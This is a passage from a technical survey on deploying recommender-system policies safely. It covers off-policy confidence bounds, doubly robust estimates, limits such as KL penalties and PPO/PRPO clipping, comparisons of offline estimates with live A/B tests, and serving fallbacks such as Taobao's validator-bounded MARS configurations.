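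The bound does not correct for this, because its proof assumes the candidate was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. The clipping level $c$ must also be chosen on separate data, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the data to choose it and compute the bound on the rest. In Adobe's experiments on bank websites, Theocharous and colleagues also kept each user in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

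### Adobe's safe improvement loop

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), turned the bound into an algorithm that either returns a new policy or reports that it found no solution. The 2020 paper by Theocharous and colleagues presents it as Adobe's method for safe deployment. The incremental version, Daedalus, repeats the following steps:

1. Serve users with whichever approved policy has the highest predicted value. At first the only approved policy is the baseline.
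2. Put a fifth of the new user histories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. Search the training set for one candidate, preferring policies that seem likely to pass the test.
4. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test set. If it falls short of the threshold, keep the current policy and collect more data.
5. If the bound clears the threshold and the candidate also looks better than every approved policy, approve it and start a new test set.

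The test set gets the larger share of the data because the bound needs so much. When data are scarce, a variant of the method mixes the candidate policy with the baseline, which keeps the two policies close and makes the test easier to pass.

The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the risk of error adds up, as it does over weekly releases, to as much as $k\delta$ after $k$ rounds. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless prefer a second version that keeps test data from earlier rounds. This breaks the rule about fresh data because earlier test results influence later candidates. They expect the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh this slight dependence.

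The experiments used simulators, where the researchers could check each policy's true value. The threshold was the estimated value of the initial policy, and the permitted error rate was 5%. In a digital marketing simulator built from a large company's website data, the algorithm never approved a policy whose true value was below the threshold. In the hill-climbing car simulator, it approved such a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases.

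The bound requires a lot of data. In the earlier of the two 2015 papers, Thomas and colleagues simulated a website where users clicked on about 0.38% of the advertisements they saw. The new policy raised this to about 0.43%, an improvement of roughly 12%, but the bound needed two million user histories to confirm with 95% confidence that there was any improvement. Clicks on the example feed are more than ten times as common, which greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

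Theocharous and colleagues also applied the bounds to real traffic from two banks. In the larger data set, customers made 4,000,000 visits and saw one of 12 offers each time. Validation and testing used only the 250,000 visits served by a random strategy. A model trained for immediate clicks had the better bound on click rate, and one trained for long-term clicks had the better bound on clicks per visitor. Both results are offline estimates. They also warn against adding randomness to a candidate policy to make it easier to evaluate against random logs, because this makes the policy worse. Two candidates are comparable only if they are equally random.

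Later algorithms that explore on live traffic, including Safe OPG and DEPSUE, use the same bound.

### Where the test breaks

Suppose a candidate policy would show a new item on 10% of requests, and would get a 5.00% click rate on the rest. The logging policy never showed the item, so the weighted estimate counts no clicks on it and comes to 4.50%. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound remains valid in this case, since missing actions can only lower it. The self-normalised estimate can be too high, because it divides by the average weight, which is 0.9 here. The result is 5.00%, even if nobody would ever click on the new item and the true rate would be 4.50%.

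Logged randomisation fills these gaps. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, describe using a randomised policy to pick the artwork or video preview for a small fraction of traffic and recording the exact probability of each choice. They consider these exact probabilities the most important ingredient in offline metrics that track live results. If the random choices had a 3% click rate on the example feed, randomising 1% of traffic would lose 200 clicks a day, a fifth of the permitted loss.

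Wrong probabilities are more dangerous than missing ones because they can raise the bound. If the rare item's logged probability is 0.1% but its real probability was 0.2%, the item collects twice as many clicks as it should, and each still counts 100 times. A candidate worth 4.88% then gets an estimate of 5.26%, and more data only make the team more confident in the wrong number. One warning sign would be that the weights average about 1.1 instead of 1. Malmir and colleagues explain that such errors arise easily at Meta because auctions, caching, audience targeting and business rules change what people see after the ranker has made its choice, and nobody logs the combined probability.

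A doubly robust estimate reduces the damage. It starts with a reward model $\hat r$, which predicts the reward of any action in any context, and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the model correctly predicts 3.8% for the rare item, the errors in brackets average zero, so a wrong weight on them matters little. If the model is wrong, the correction repairs the estimate only when the probabilities are right.

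*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested this by replacing exact probabilities with estimated ones. The error of plain importance weighting grew several-fold, while the doubly robust error barely changed. The effective sample size was a good warning sign of unreliable estimates when the probabilities were exact, but it was misleading when they were poorly estimated. Doubly robust estimation requires a team to train and maintain a second model. It can also produce negative terms, for which the bound above is not proven, so the team needs a different interval, such as a bootstrap.

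Long lists can have extreme weights even when every probability is correct, because a list's weight is the product of the ratios for its positions. If a candidate is twice as likely as the logging policy to make each of ten choices, the list has a weight of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and clipping at 10 removes 99% of that weight. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that standard inequalities give wide and uninformative intervals when weights have such a large range. For a series of visits, Theocharous and colleagues weight each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, which lowers the variance without adding bias. A team can similarly weight each position in a list separately, but it then has to assume that a click on one item does not depend on its neighbours, which is false for a row of near-identical templates.

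Testing many candidates on the same held-out data makes it more likely that one passes by luck, because the chances of error add up here too. The simplest correction divides the error probability allowed for each candidate by the number of candidates, so with twenty of them it falls from 5% to 0.25%. For the candidate with 500,000 requests, this lowers the bound from 5.06% to 5.00%. It still passes, but the number of requests it needs to pass rises from about 134,000 to 243,000. Testing fewer candidates keeps that number lower. Kong and colleagues first check whether a simple model can use a candidate set of features to predict a title's most popular image or clip, and drop the sets that do badly. Only two sets of video features went on to the full offline evaluation and the A/B test.

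Behaviour can also change after the platform has collected its data. Theocharous and colleagues evaluated a new policy on about 300,000 records from a hotel and entertainment company. Within several days, its estimated click rate fell from near 10% to almost zero and then recovered. An average over the whole period would have predicted the next day badly, even though it described the past reasonably well. They treated the estimates as a time series and forecast the next value, which cut the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025. On a bank's more stable data, the forecast did as well as the average. The forecast has no guarantee, and they consider one infeasible in general. Using only recent data is simpler, but a shorter log lowers the bound, as the 50,000-request row shows.

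The logging policy may also change. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluated the final version of a teaching system on records from all its earlier versions. Plain weighting underestimated the policy's value, and self-normalised weighting overestimated it. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to look for drift.

### How well offline estimates have predicted live tests

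The bounds rest on assumptions that may not hold on a real platform. Checking those assumptions requires comparing offline estimates with A/B tests, as recent papers from Netflix, Airbnb and Meta do.

Netflix has the best conditions, with exact probabilities from randomised traffic. For video previews, Kong and colleagues found offline gains of 0.332% and 0.380% for two new models, and streaming gains of 0.187% and 0.193% in the live test. The models ranked in the same order both times, but their live results are too close for the ranking to mean much. In the artwork tests, one model had offline gains of 2.2% and 1.7% on two of the five image formats, but its overall effect in the live test was indistinguishable from zero. The model that succeeded online had an offline gain of 5.7% on its best format. The metrics may explain part of the discrepancy, since each offline figure covers a single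 format and the live figure covers everything a member sees.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), also from Netflix, estimates how much each row of titles adds to the home page. The estimates closely matched the results of live tests that removed rows. The team clipped extreme probabilities and ignored rows with fewer than 100 observations.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compared 30 experiments with later A/B tests of the same changes and found a correlation of 0.65, which means that one set of results accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. Airbnb's method runs on live searches and uses the results that the other ranker would have returned. An old log lacks this information, so I expect a test on logs alone to predict A/B results less well.

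Meta's results are the weakest and came from the hardest conditions. Malmir and colleagues had no logged probabilities, so they trained a classifier to distinguish the policies' choices and derived the weights from its outputs. Five candidate policies and the production policy each served part of the live traffic, which gave the true click rates. The researchers then repeated the offline evaluation on 50 random subsamples of the data.

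| Offline method | How often it picked the best of five | Average error in the estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 20% | n/a |
| Importance weighting | 24% | 4.14% |
| Reward model alone, trained to suit the candidates | 40% | 11.56% |
| Doubly robust, with the same reward model | 44% | 2.04% |

The same doubly robust method picked the best candidate at least 90% of the time in Meta's simulator, where the candidates' values were about 5% apart. The real candidates were nearly tied. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied candidates loses little value, so the low success rates are less serious than they look. Errors in the estimated values matter more when checking whether a candidate stays above a floor. An average error of 2.04% is as large as the example feed's entire permitted loss, so a candidate with an estimate equal to the baseline's could easily be at or below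 the floor.

Malmir and colleagues propose a rule for when to trust the offline choice. They estimate the share of each candidate's recommendations that has little or no support in the log. If twice the largest share exceeds the loss the team can accept, they send the candidates to an A/B test. The rule assumes unlimited data and the worst possible reward on every unsupported recommendation. If the team running the example feed can accept a loss of 0.1 percentage points, the unsupported share can be at most 0.05%, or 500 requests a day. In Meta's simulator, even the candidates closest to the logging policy had an average unsupported share of about 12%, so a team that followed the rule literally would send almost every candidate to a live test.

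## Limiting how far one update moves the policy

Besides testing a candidate offline after training, a team can restrict the training itself to favour policies close to the logging policy, the one that collected the data. On the example feed, a day's log holds about 950,000 showings of the favourite item but only about 1,000 of each rarely shown item. A policy that stays near the logging policy gets most of its value from items whose click rates the team knows well.

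### What closeness guarantees without any evidence

Suppose that the team knows nothing about a new model except that rewards cannot be negative. If, in every context, the new policy shows each item at least 98% as often as the baseline $\pi_b$ does, then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big] \;\ge\; 0.98\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_b(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big] = 0.98\,V(\pi_b).$$

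The feed's click rate then stays at or above 4.90%, even if nobody clicks on the new choices. The team can meet this condition by letting the baseline decide a random 98% of requests and the new model the other 2%. But even if people clicked twice as often on the new model's choices, the overall rate would rise only from 5.00% to 5.10%.

The new model can decide a larger share of requests, such as 20%, if an offline test shows that its value is at least 4.50%, because the combined value is then at least $0.8 \times 5.00\% + 0.2 \times 4.50\% = 4.90\%$. The methods below apply the same idea item by item, so the policy can change more where the log has more data.

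### Penalising uncertain estimates

Without a limit, training maximizes the policy's estimated value. The lucky item from the offline test appears to earn 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for the favourite, so the resulting policy would show the lucky item on every request and actually earn 3.8%.

Counterfactual risk minimisation, which Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2015, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, gives the objective as

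$$\max_\pi \;\; \hat V(\pi) \;-\; \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the weighted rewards and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. With $\lambda = 1$ and one day's log, the best choice between the two items is to show the lucky one on about 1% of requests. The resulting policy is worth 4.99%. The team still doesn't know that the item is worse than the favourite, but the mistake now costs very little.

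The penalty shrinks as the log grows. If the item kept its 5.2% rate over a hundred days, the same objective would give it all of the traffic. This is reasonable if the only concern was that the rate might be due to chance. But if an app fault had doubled the taps on that item, a hundred days of data would contain the same fault, and the penalty would still have almost disappeared.

### Measuring how different two policies are

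Calculating the sample variance takes a full pass through the training data, which is expensive for large logs. Gupta describes a later version by Hang Wu and May Wang that penalises a measure of the difference between the policies instead. It uses the exponentiated Rényi divergence

$$d_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\Big)^{2}\Big],$$

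which is the average squared importance weight. It equals 1 when the policies are identical. For a candidate that shows the rare item on 10% of requests and the favourite on the rest, it is 10.85. Dividing a day's 1,000,000 requests by 10.85 gives about 92,000, the effective sample size from the offline test. A limit on this divergence is therefore a minimum on the effective sample size. If the candidate shows the item on only 1% of requests, the divergence is 1.13 and the effective sample size is about 884,000.

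The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\Big].$$

The KL divergence is 0 for identical policies and infinite if the candidate shows an item that the logging policy never showed. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of requests that move from one item to another is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL limit of 0.0008 keeps that share to at most 2%.

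Because KL is an average, it can stay low even when the probabilities of rare items change a lot. The faulty update in the earlier example raised harmful views from 1,000 to 1,300 a day, yet its KL divergence could be as low as 0.00004, far below the limit. A rule that no item's probability may rise by more than 20% would have blocked that update. But such a rule also blocks harmless changes to thousands of obscure items, so a team might apply it only to the categories it worries about.

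A team can use each of the two divergences as a penalty or as a limit. A penalty still allows a large move if the estimated value is high enough, but with a limit the team rejects any policy beyond it, whatever that policy's estimated value.

### Clipping the ratio

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. It needs neither a variance nor a divergence. Write $w$ for the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and $A$ for the advantage, meaning how much better the response was than expected. For each recorded action, PPO maximises

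$$\min\big(w A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy showed an item on 10% of requests. If people liked the item more than expected, raising its probability improves the objective up to 12% and no further. If they liked it less, the gain from lowering its probability stops at 8%. This has a different purpose from clipping in the offline test, which makes an estimate less noisy. Here clipping removes the reward for moving further.

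A flat objective doesn't stop the policy from moving further. One large training step can raise a well-liked item's probability from 11% to 30%. Training on similar items can do the same, because they share parameters in the model. The objective is still flat at 30%, so the recorded clicks on the item don't bring its probability back down.

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) identifies this flat region as one of three structural faults in objectives built on ratios. The second is that downward updates have no limit. If the old policy showed an item on 0.1% of requests and the current one shows it on 5%, the ratio of 50 makes the correction for a bad response 50 times as strong. The third is that the objectives don't account for how confident the policy already is. Going from 0.1% to 0.12% moves 200 of the feed's daily requests and going from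 50% to 60% moves 100,000, yet both have a ratio of 1.2. The paper proposes an objective that uses every response, limits upward and downward updates equally and accounts for confidence.

Clipping can still determine whether training is stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed parts of a related algorithm while training a small language model on school mathematics. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, while a basic algorithm without clipping collapsed. The experiments also showed a trade-off between learning speed and stability. Recommenders have much noisier rewards than mathematics problems, so the result may not apply exactly.

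| Method | Does it bound the policy that users get? |
|---|---|
| Variance or divergence penalty | No. A high estimate can outweigh it. |
| Ratio clipping in training | No. It only removes the gain from moving further. |
| Divergence limit, checked on the finished policy | Yes, on average over the requests in the check |
| Ratio limit, checked for every item and context | Yes, for each item |
| Random mixture with the baseline | Yes, by construction |

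The methods work well together. A team can train with a penalty or clipping, then measure the finished policy on recorded contexts and mix it with the baseline if it has moved too far. If training has raised the chance of recommending an item from 10% to 30% and the limit is 12%, letting the new model decide one request in ten and the baseline decide the rest brings the chance down to 12%. Limiting changes to the model's parameters is no substitute, because a small change in them can alter many recommendations.

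### Ranked lists

When a feed shows several items at once, the action is the whole list, and any particular list is extremely rare. With 51 items and five places, there are about 282 million possible lists. Even a million requests a day would leave nearly all of them without data, and two policies whose lists always differ only in the order of the last two items would count as completely different.

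Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, compare how much attention each item gets instead. They assume a position-based click model, in which people click on an item if they examine its position and find the item relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examine} \mid \text{rank}) \times P(\text{relevant}).$$

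The exposure $\rho(d)$ of item $d$ is the probability that a user examines it, averaged over the lists that the policy might show. Dividing by the total exposure $Z$ turns these figures into shares $\rho'(d)$ that add up to 1. The divergence between two rankers is then

$$d_2(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_d \rho_0'(d)\Big(\frac{\rho'(d)}{\rho_0'(d)}\Big)^{2}\Big],$$

where $q$ is a search query or, for a feed, a request. In the paper's simulations, the chance that a user examines an item is 1 at the top, 1/4 in second place, 1/9 in third, and so on down to fifth. If a new ranker swaps the items in fourth and fifth place, the divergence is 1.01. If it swaps the first and the fifth, the divergence is 17.4.

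Training maximises the estimated clicks minus a penalty based on this divergence. The guarantee behind it, in the corrected form from Gupta's thesis, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$U(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat U(\pi) \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; d_2(\rho \,\|\, \rho_0)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}},$$

where $U$ is the expected number of clicks, $\hat U$ its estimate and $N$ the number of logged requests. The 2023 paper had overlooked the last term. This term is the same for every policy, so adding it weakens the guarantee but leaves the training objective unchanged.

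The bound is too loose to serve as a release test for the example feed. If the candidate is identical to the logging policy and people always examine the single item, $d_2$ and $Z$ are both 1. With a day's data and $\delta = 5\%$, the two penalties together then lower the estimate by 0.87 percentage points, to 4.13%. Reducing them to the margin of 0.1 points would take 76 days of data, or 38 days with a tighter form of the bound from the same proof. The bound is loose because the proof allows for every item being relevant to everyone, while people click on only 5% of what they see. The formula is more useful as a penalty in training.

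The experiments used Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella, three public collections of search queries in which human judges had graded each document's relevance. The researchers trained a "production" ranker on 3% of the graded queries and simulated clicks on its results. They then trained new rankers on the clicks alone. They scored the rankers with NDCG@5, which rates the order of the top five results from 0 to 1.

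| Data set | Production ranker | 400 interactions, standard weighting | 400 interactions, exposure penalty | 1 billion interactions, standard weighting | 1 billion interactions, exposure penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Webscope | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

With little data, standard weighting produced rankers up to 11% worse than the one in production. The penalty almost eliminated this loss and did not measurably reduce performance once data were plentiful. On Istella, it cut the number of interactions the new ranker needed to match the production ranker from 11,000 to about 400. A penalty based on whole lists did much worse on the same dataset, scoring 0.449 after 400 interactions. The researchers had to estimate the production ranker's probabilities from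 the log, and they suspect that the whole-list penalty made the new ranker reproduce the exact logged lists.

### When users don't click as the model assumes

In those simulations, users behaved exactly as the method assumed. Real users may behave differently, and bots or logging faults can produce clicks that have little to do with relevance. To address this, *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extends the exposure penalty to doubly robust estimates and to a click model in which people also click on irrelevant results near the top because they trust those positions. It also introduces proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), which adapts PPO's clipping to ranked lists and limits how far an update moves the policy without assuming anything about users.

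PRPO clips the ratio between an item's weight under the new ranker, $\omega(d \mid q)$, and its weight under the production ranker, $\omega_0(d \mid q)$. The weight reflects how prominent an item's position is, for example $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$. If $r(d \mid q)$ is the item's estimated relevance, scaled by its old weight, the objective is

$$\sum_{q,d} f\Big(\frac{\omega(d \mid q)}{\omega_0(d \mid q)},\, r(d \mid q)\Big), \qquad f(x, r) = \begin{cases} \min(x, \epsilon_+)\, r & \text{if } r \ge 0,\\ \max(x, \epsilon_-)\, r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

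With $\epsilon_+ = 1.15$, training doesn't reward moving an item above fourth place if the production ranker put it sixth, or above third if the ranker put it fourth. A burst of fake clicks therefore doesn't create an incentive to move an item straight to the top.

The tests used the same three data sets. When clicks followed the assumed model, PRPO and the extended penalty both matched the production ranker after about 500 queries, while the plain doubly robust method was much worse than the production ranker with fewer than 100,000 queries. The researchers then reversed the click probabilities, so that a perfect result in first place never got a click and an irrelevant one got a click 35% of the time. At every setting they tried, the ranker with the extended penalty kept getting worse as the data grew. PRPO's largest losses were about 12% on Yahoo! Webscope, 10% on MSLR-WEB30k and 20% on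 Istella. According to a short version of the paper, *Proximal Ranking Policy Optimization for Practical Safety in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024), PRPO's performance was stable after about a million queries.

The penalty failed because it weakens as data accumulate, which helps against random error but not against misleading clicks. PRPO can have the same weakness. In the tests with normal clicks, its clipping range widened with the amount of data $N$, with a lower bound of $100/N$ and an upper bound of $N/100$. After 10,000 queries, an item's weight could therefore change by a factor of 100 before clipping had any effect. In the tests with reversed clicks, the range stayed fixed. The good results with plentiful data and the bounded losses therefore come from different settings, and a team has to choose between them or keep some limit that doesn't weaken as data accumulate.

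Gupta and colleagues prove that for any permitted loss, some clipping range keeps PRPO's loss within it. Their proof uses the range that allows no change, so the new ranking is the same as the old one and the loss is zero. This is a weaker result than their description of PRPO as unconditionally safe suggests, because a team can't use it to find a wider range that would keep the loss under 2%. The simulated losses of 10% to 20% occurred with clipping tight enough to bound the damage but far too loose for a limit like the example feed's.

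Gupta's thesis adds two limitations that apply to both exposure penalties and PRPO. The rankers must include some randomness, which not every product can allow, and all of the ranking experiments used simulated clicks. Gupta lists A/B tests with real users as future work.

### Tencent's band around the baseline

Tencent has tested a related idea on live traffic. Its recommender predicts several responses to each video, such as a click, a like and the time spent watching, and combines the predictions into one score. *An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that sets the weights of this combination for each user. The policy outputs ten numbers, each scaled to between −1 and 1.

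To collect data, the system adds a random amount between −0.15 and 0.15 to each of the baseline's numbers. Training then applies no penalty for distance from the baseline while the new policy's numbers stay within that same band. Outside the band, the penalty rises exponentially. With the published settings, it multiplies by about 2.7 for each further 0.09. Training also uses 24 separate value estimates and penalises choices on which they disagree. These penalties discourage moves outside the band but don't rule them out.

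Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods limited the policy too strictly because they were built without knowledge of how the data had been collected. Tencent's engineers know the exact band the data covers, so they can let the policy move freely within it. In a one-week A/B test, users of the new system watched 4.64% more videos for longer than ten seconds and spent 1.74% more time watching than users of an older method that gradually mutates and selects small models. The best competing reinforcement-learning method raised the same measures by 2.09% and 1.15%. The system has been live in several Tencent products since July 2023.

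The competing methods also learned from differently collected data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the band. Both reported metrics measure engagement, and a week is too short to show whether people eventually leave.

Tencent also trains progressively. After each day of data collection, the newly trained policy becomes the baseline for the next round, so the band moves with it. This raised the offline ranking score from 0.7941 to 0.7953, compared with 0.7836 for the older method. But over five rounds, one of the ten numbers could move by up to 0.75, more than a third of its range, without any penalty.

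### How permitted steps add up

If every update may lose 2% against the previous version, twenty updates can leave

$$0.98^{20} = 67\%$$

of the original value. The example feed would fall from 5.00% to 3.34%, and it would already be below the original floor after the second update. Probabilities can change even faster. An item shown on 10% of requests can reach $10\% \times 1.2^{10} = 62\%$ after ten updates that each allow a ratio of 1.2. In PPO, an update can be a single round of training, so all ten may happen before one release.

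These are worst cases, since most teams release updates because they expect them to help. But losses too small to notice also add up. With a 0.5% loss, the feed loses 250 clicks a day, about as much as the daily total typically varies by chance. If every weekly release for a year reduced clicks by 0.5%, clicks would be down 23% by the end of the year.

Measuring against a fixed reference stops this accumulation. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework for recommenders that generate an item's code piece by piece, can combine both kinds of reference in one objective. It clips the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to those of the policy that produced the latest training examples, and adds a KL penalty for distance from a separate reference model. An item-level check is still necessary because the clipping applies to each piece of the code separately. If a code has three pieces and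 the probability of each may rise by a factor of 1.2, the item's probability can rise by a factor of 1.73 in one update.

The main objection to a fixed reference is that it becomes obsolete. The reference gives zero probability to items added since the team froze it, so any policy that shows one of them has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. A news feed would have this problem within hours. A strict limit also blocks improvements. If the best policy would show an item on 60% of requests and the reference shows it on 10%, a maximum ratio of 1.5 caps it at 15%, however strong the evidence becomes.

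The objection is convincing for limits on individual items, but much less convincing for a limit on value. The version now in production generated the policy's newest data, so it is the right reference for deciding how far to trust the log, while the approved version is the right one for measuring how much the platform has lost. A team can keep a small group of users on the approved version and require the current one to earn at least 98% as much. It can also limit the traffic that broad categories receive, since these change less often than items, and give new items a separate allowance.

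The team still has to renew the reference from time to time. If it allows a 2% loss between renewals and renews the reference every quarter, the permitted loss over a year is at most 8%. If it renews the reference every week with the same allowance, the losses could compound to 65% over a year.

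## Building the fallback into the serving system

A policy can pass the offline test, stay close to the baseline and still fail to return a recommendation because a server is overloaded or a data table is missing. The serving system then has a fraction of a second to find something else to show. On the example feed, a blank page gets no clicks, so an outage affecting all users reaches the day's permitted loss of 1,000 clicks in about 29 minutes.

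### One request through the chain

Suppose the feed has 400 milliseconds to answer a request and gives the learned policy 200 of them. If no list arrives in that time, the server looks for the last list the policy made for this user. If it finds none, it runs the production configuration, the tested models and settings used for everyone before the new policy. If that also fails, the server tries a popularity list, and then falls back to a default item or an empty slot.

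| What the server tries | When it moves on | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy's output | The output is late, unreadable or low in confidence, or an operator has switched the policy off | A fresh personalised list |
| Latest valid cached output | The entry is missing, expired or fails a validity check | A personalised list that may ignore recent activity |
| Production configuration | A model call fails or time runs out | The recommendations that people had before |
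| Popularity list | The list is missing or its items are unavailable | The same items as others with that language and device |
| Default item or empty slot | Nothing is left to try | One fixed item, or a page without that row |

Each attempt can use only the time left by the earlier ones. If the production configuration needs 250 milliseconds, it cannot finish in time for a request on which the learned policy has already used 200. *LIGE-GR* (2026) describes a recommender that avoids this problem. It first scores every candidate separately and keeps the scores, then builds the list with a slower method. If the slower step exceeds its time limit or a call fails, the system builds a simpler list from the stored scores without calling the slower model again.

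A fallback can also replace a single input. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a retrieval system in which the server reads stored vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise a user's behaviour. If the newest vector is not ready, the server uses the previous one or leaves out optional features, and the usual model still runs.

A serving system must check that a cached entry is still safe to use. *TGR* (2026) accepts a stored record only if it has not expired, the deployed model and feature format support it, and it belongs to the current codebook, the table that translates codes into items. A code from an old codebook could point to the wrong item. Canva also removes duplicates, invalid item numbers and deleted images from the finished results.

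Low confidence is the hardest trigger to set, because a model can be confident and wrong. The length of a user's history is a simpler signal. *CascadeRec* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the business-software company Workday in which language models reorder a list of candidates. In tests on public Amazon data, for users with a single recorded interaction, reordering lowered ranking quality relative to the original order by 30% with one model and 19% with another. On a set of film ratings, the differences for such users were too small to separate from chance, so each platform has to measure its own threshold.

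### Popular titles, hidden rows and blank pages

Netflix engineers described this kind of graceful degradation around 2010. If the recommendation system was down, the site would show popular titles instead of personalised picks. Canva does much the same on its templates page, but it hides another feature, Magic Recommendations, when it has nothing to suggest. Its engineers think showing no recommendations is often better than showing irrelevant ones.

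Hiding a row works when the rest of the page is useful, but not on a home page made of recommendations, such as YouTube's, which Tom's Guide (2026) found blank during the February 2026 outage. Downdetector, which collects outage reports, counted more than 320,000 in the United States at the peak, according to Reuters' *YouTube restores service after brief streaming disruption* (2026). Some people could still reach videos through their subscriptions, according to FOX 13's *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down?* (2026), so a list of new videos from subscribed channels might have filled the home page. Whether YouTube had such a fallback, and whether it failed too, is not public. A fallback can't help if it depends on the same broken system as the main feed, and this fault also affected YouTube Music and YouTube Kids, according to the company statement in RNZ's *Major outage on YouTube website* (2026).

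Cached results avoid a blank page, but some go stale faster than others. In *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) measured this at Netflix by replaying old data with a delay between prediction and use. They scored the predictions by mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right title comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. For predictions of long-term taste, the average changed by at most 4%. For short-term engagement, which depends on what a person has just watched, it fell by 31% after 24 hours and 41% after 48.

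These figures suggest different expiry times for different parts of a page. Suppose a fresh personalised list on the example feed has a click rate of 5.00% and a popularity list has 4.00%. If clicks fell by the same 31%, a day-old personalised list would have a rate of 3.45%, so the server should skip it. A cached list should expire before it becomes worse than the next option.

With the same numbers, the feed can serve the popularity list on 10% of requests before its click rate falls to the 4.90% floor, because each of those requests loses 0.01 clicks on average. It can leave only 2% of requests blank. Requests that return to the production configuration lose no clicks against the baseline, provided that this configuration is the baseline, as it usually is.

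### A language model outside the request path at Taobao

MARS, the system at Taobao that returns to standard settings when a check fails, uses this last option heavily. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters sets up the recommendation pipeline for each user. It reads a description of the user's purchases, searches and recent behaviour, then writes a seven-part configuration. The settings include which stages to run, which retrieval methods to use and how many candidates each should supply, which prediction models to use, and how to combine their scores.

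The language model runs in the background, and the server reads the latest stored configuration with a single lookup, so no request waits for the model. However, the configuration may not match what the user is doing now. If someone browsing idly starts to look for a particular pair of shoes, the old settings stay in use until the model writes new ones or the entry expires.

The model can only choose values within set bounds. Each retrieval quota must stay within 20% of its standard value, so a method that normally supplies 800 candidates can supply between 640 and 960. Each score weight must be one of 13 values, spaced 0.05 apart and centred on the standard value. For example, the weight on predicted clicks at the ranking stage has a standard value of 1.13, so it can range from 0.83 to 1.43. The validator would reject a weight of 100, which the *MARS Technical Report* says a general language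 model may propose without guidance.

An update passes through these steps:

1. The model writes a configuration, and a validator checks its format, model names, quotas and weights.
2. If the configuration passes, the system writes it to the cache atomically, meaning that a reader finds either the complete old entry or the complete new one. If it fails, the old entry stays.
3. When a request arrives, the server checks the entry again before using it.
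4. If the entry is missing, expired, slow to load or invalid, the server uses the production configuration for that request.

The two checks catch different faults. A valid configuration can name a model that engineers later remove. Training raised the share of outputs in a valid format from 1.0% to 99.8%, so the first check still has to stop one output in 500.

A master kill switch bypasses all of this and returns every request to the production configuration. Canva instead gives each model its own switch, so engineers can turn off one model without affecting the others. A switched-off model returns generic recommendations or nothing. The switches are useful mainly because they work quickly. Some of Canva's models take 15 to 20 minutes to scale up, and its traffic peaks while most of its engineers, who are in Australia, are asleep, so the one engineer on call has to be able to act alone.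 Separate switches preserve more personalisation than a master switch but are harder to use under pressure.

### What the Taobao tests measured

Between 85% and 95% of requests, depending on the part of the site, used a valid cached configuration, and the rest got the production configuration. Two-week A/B tests on five parts of Taobao compared MARS, on 5% of each part's traffic, with a control group of the same size.

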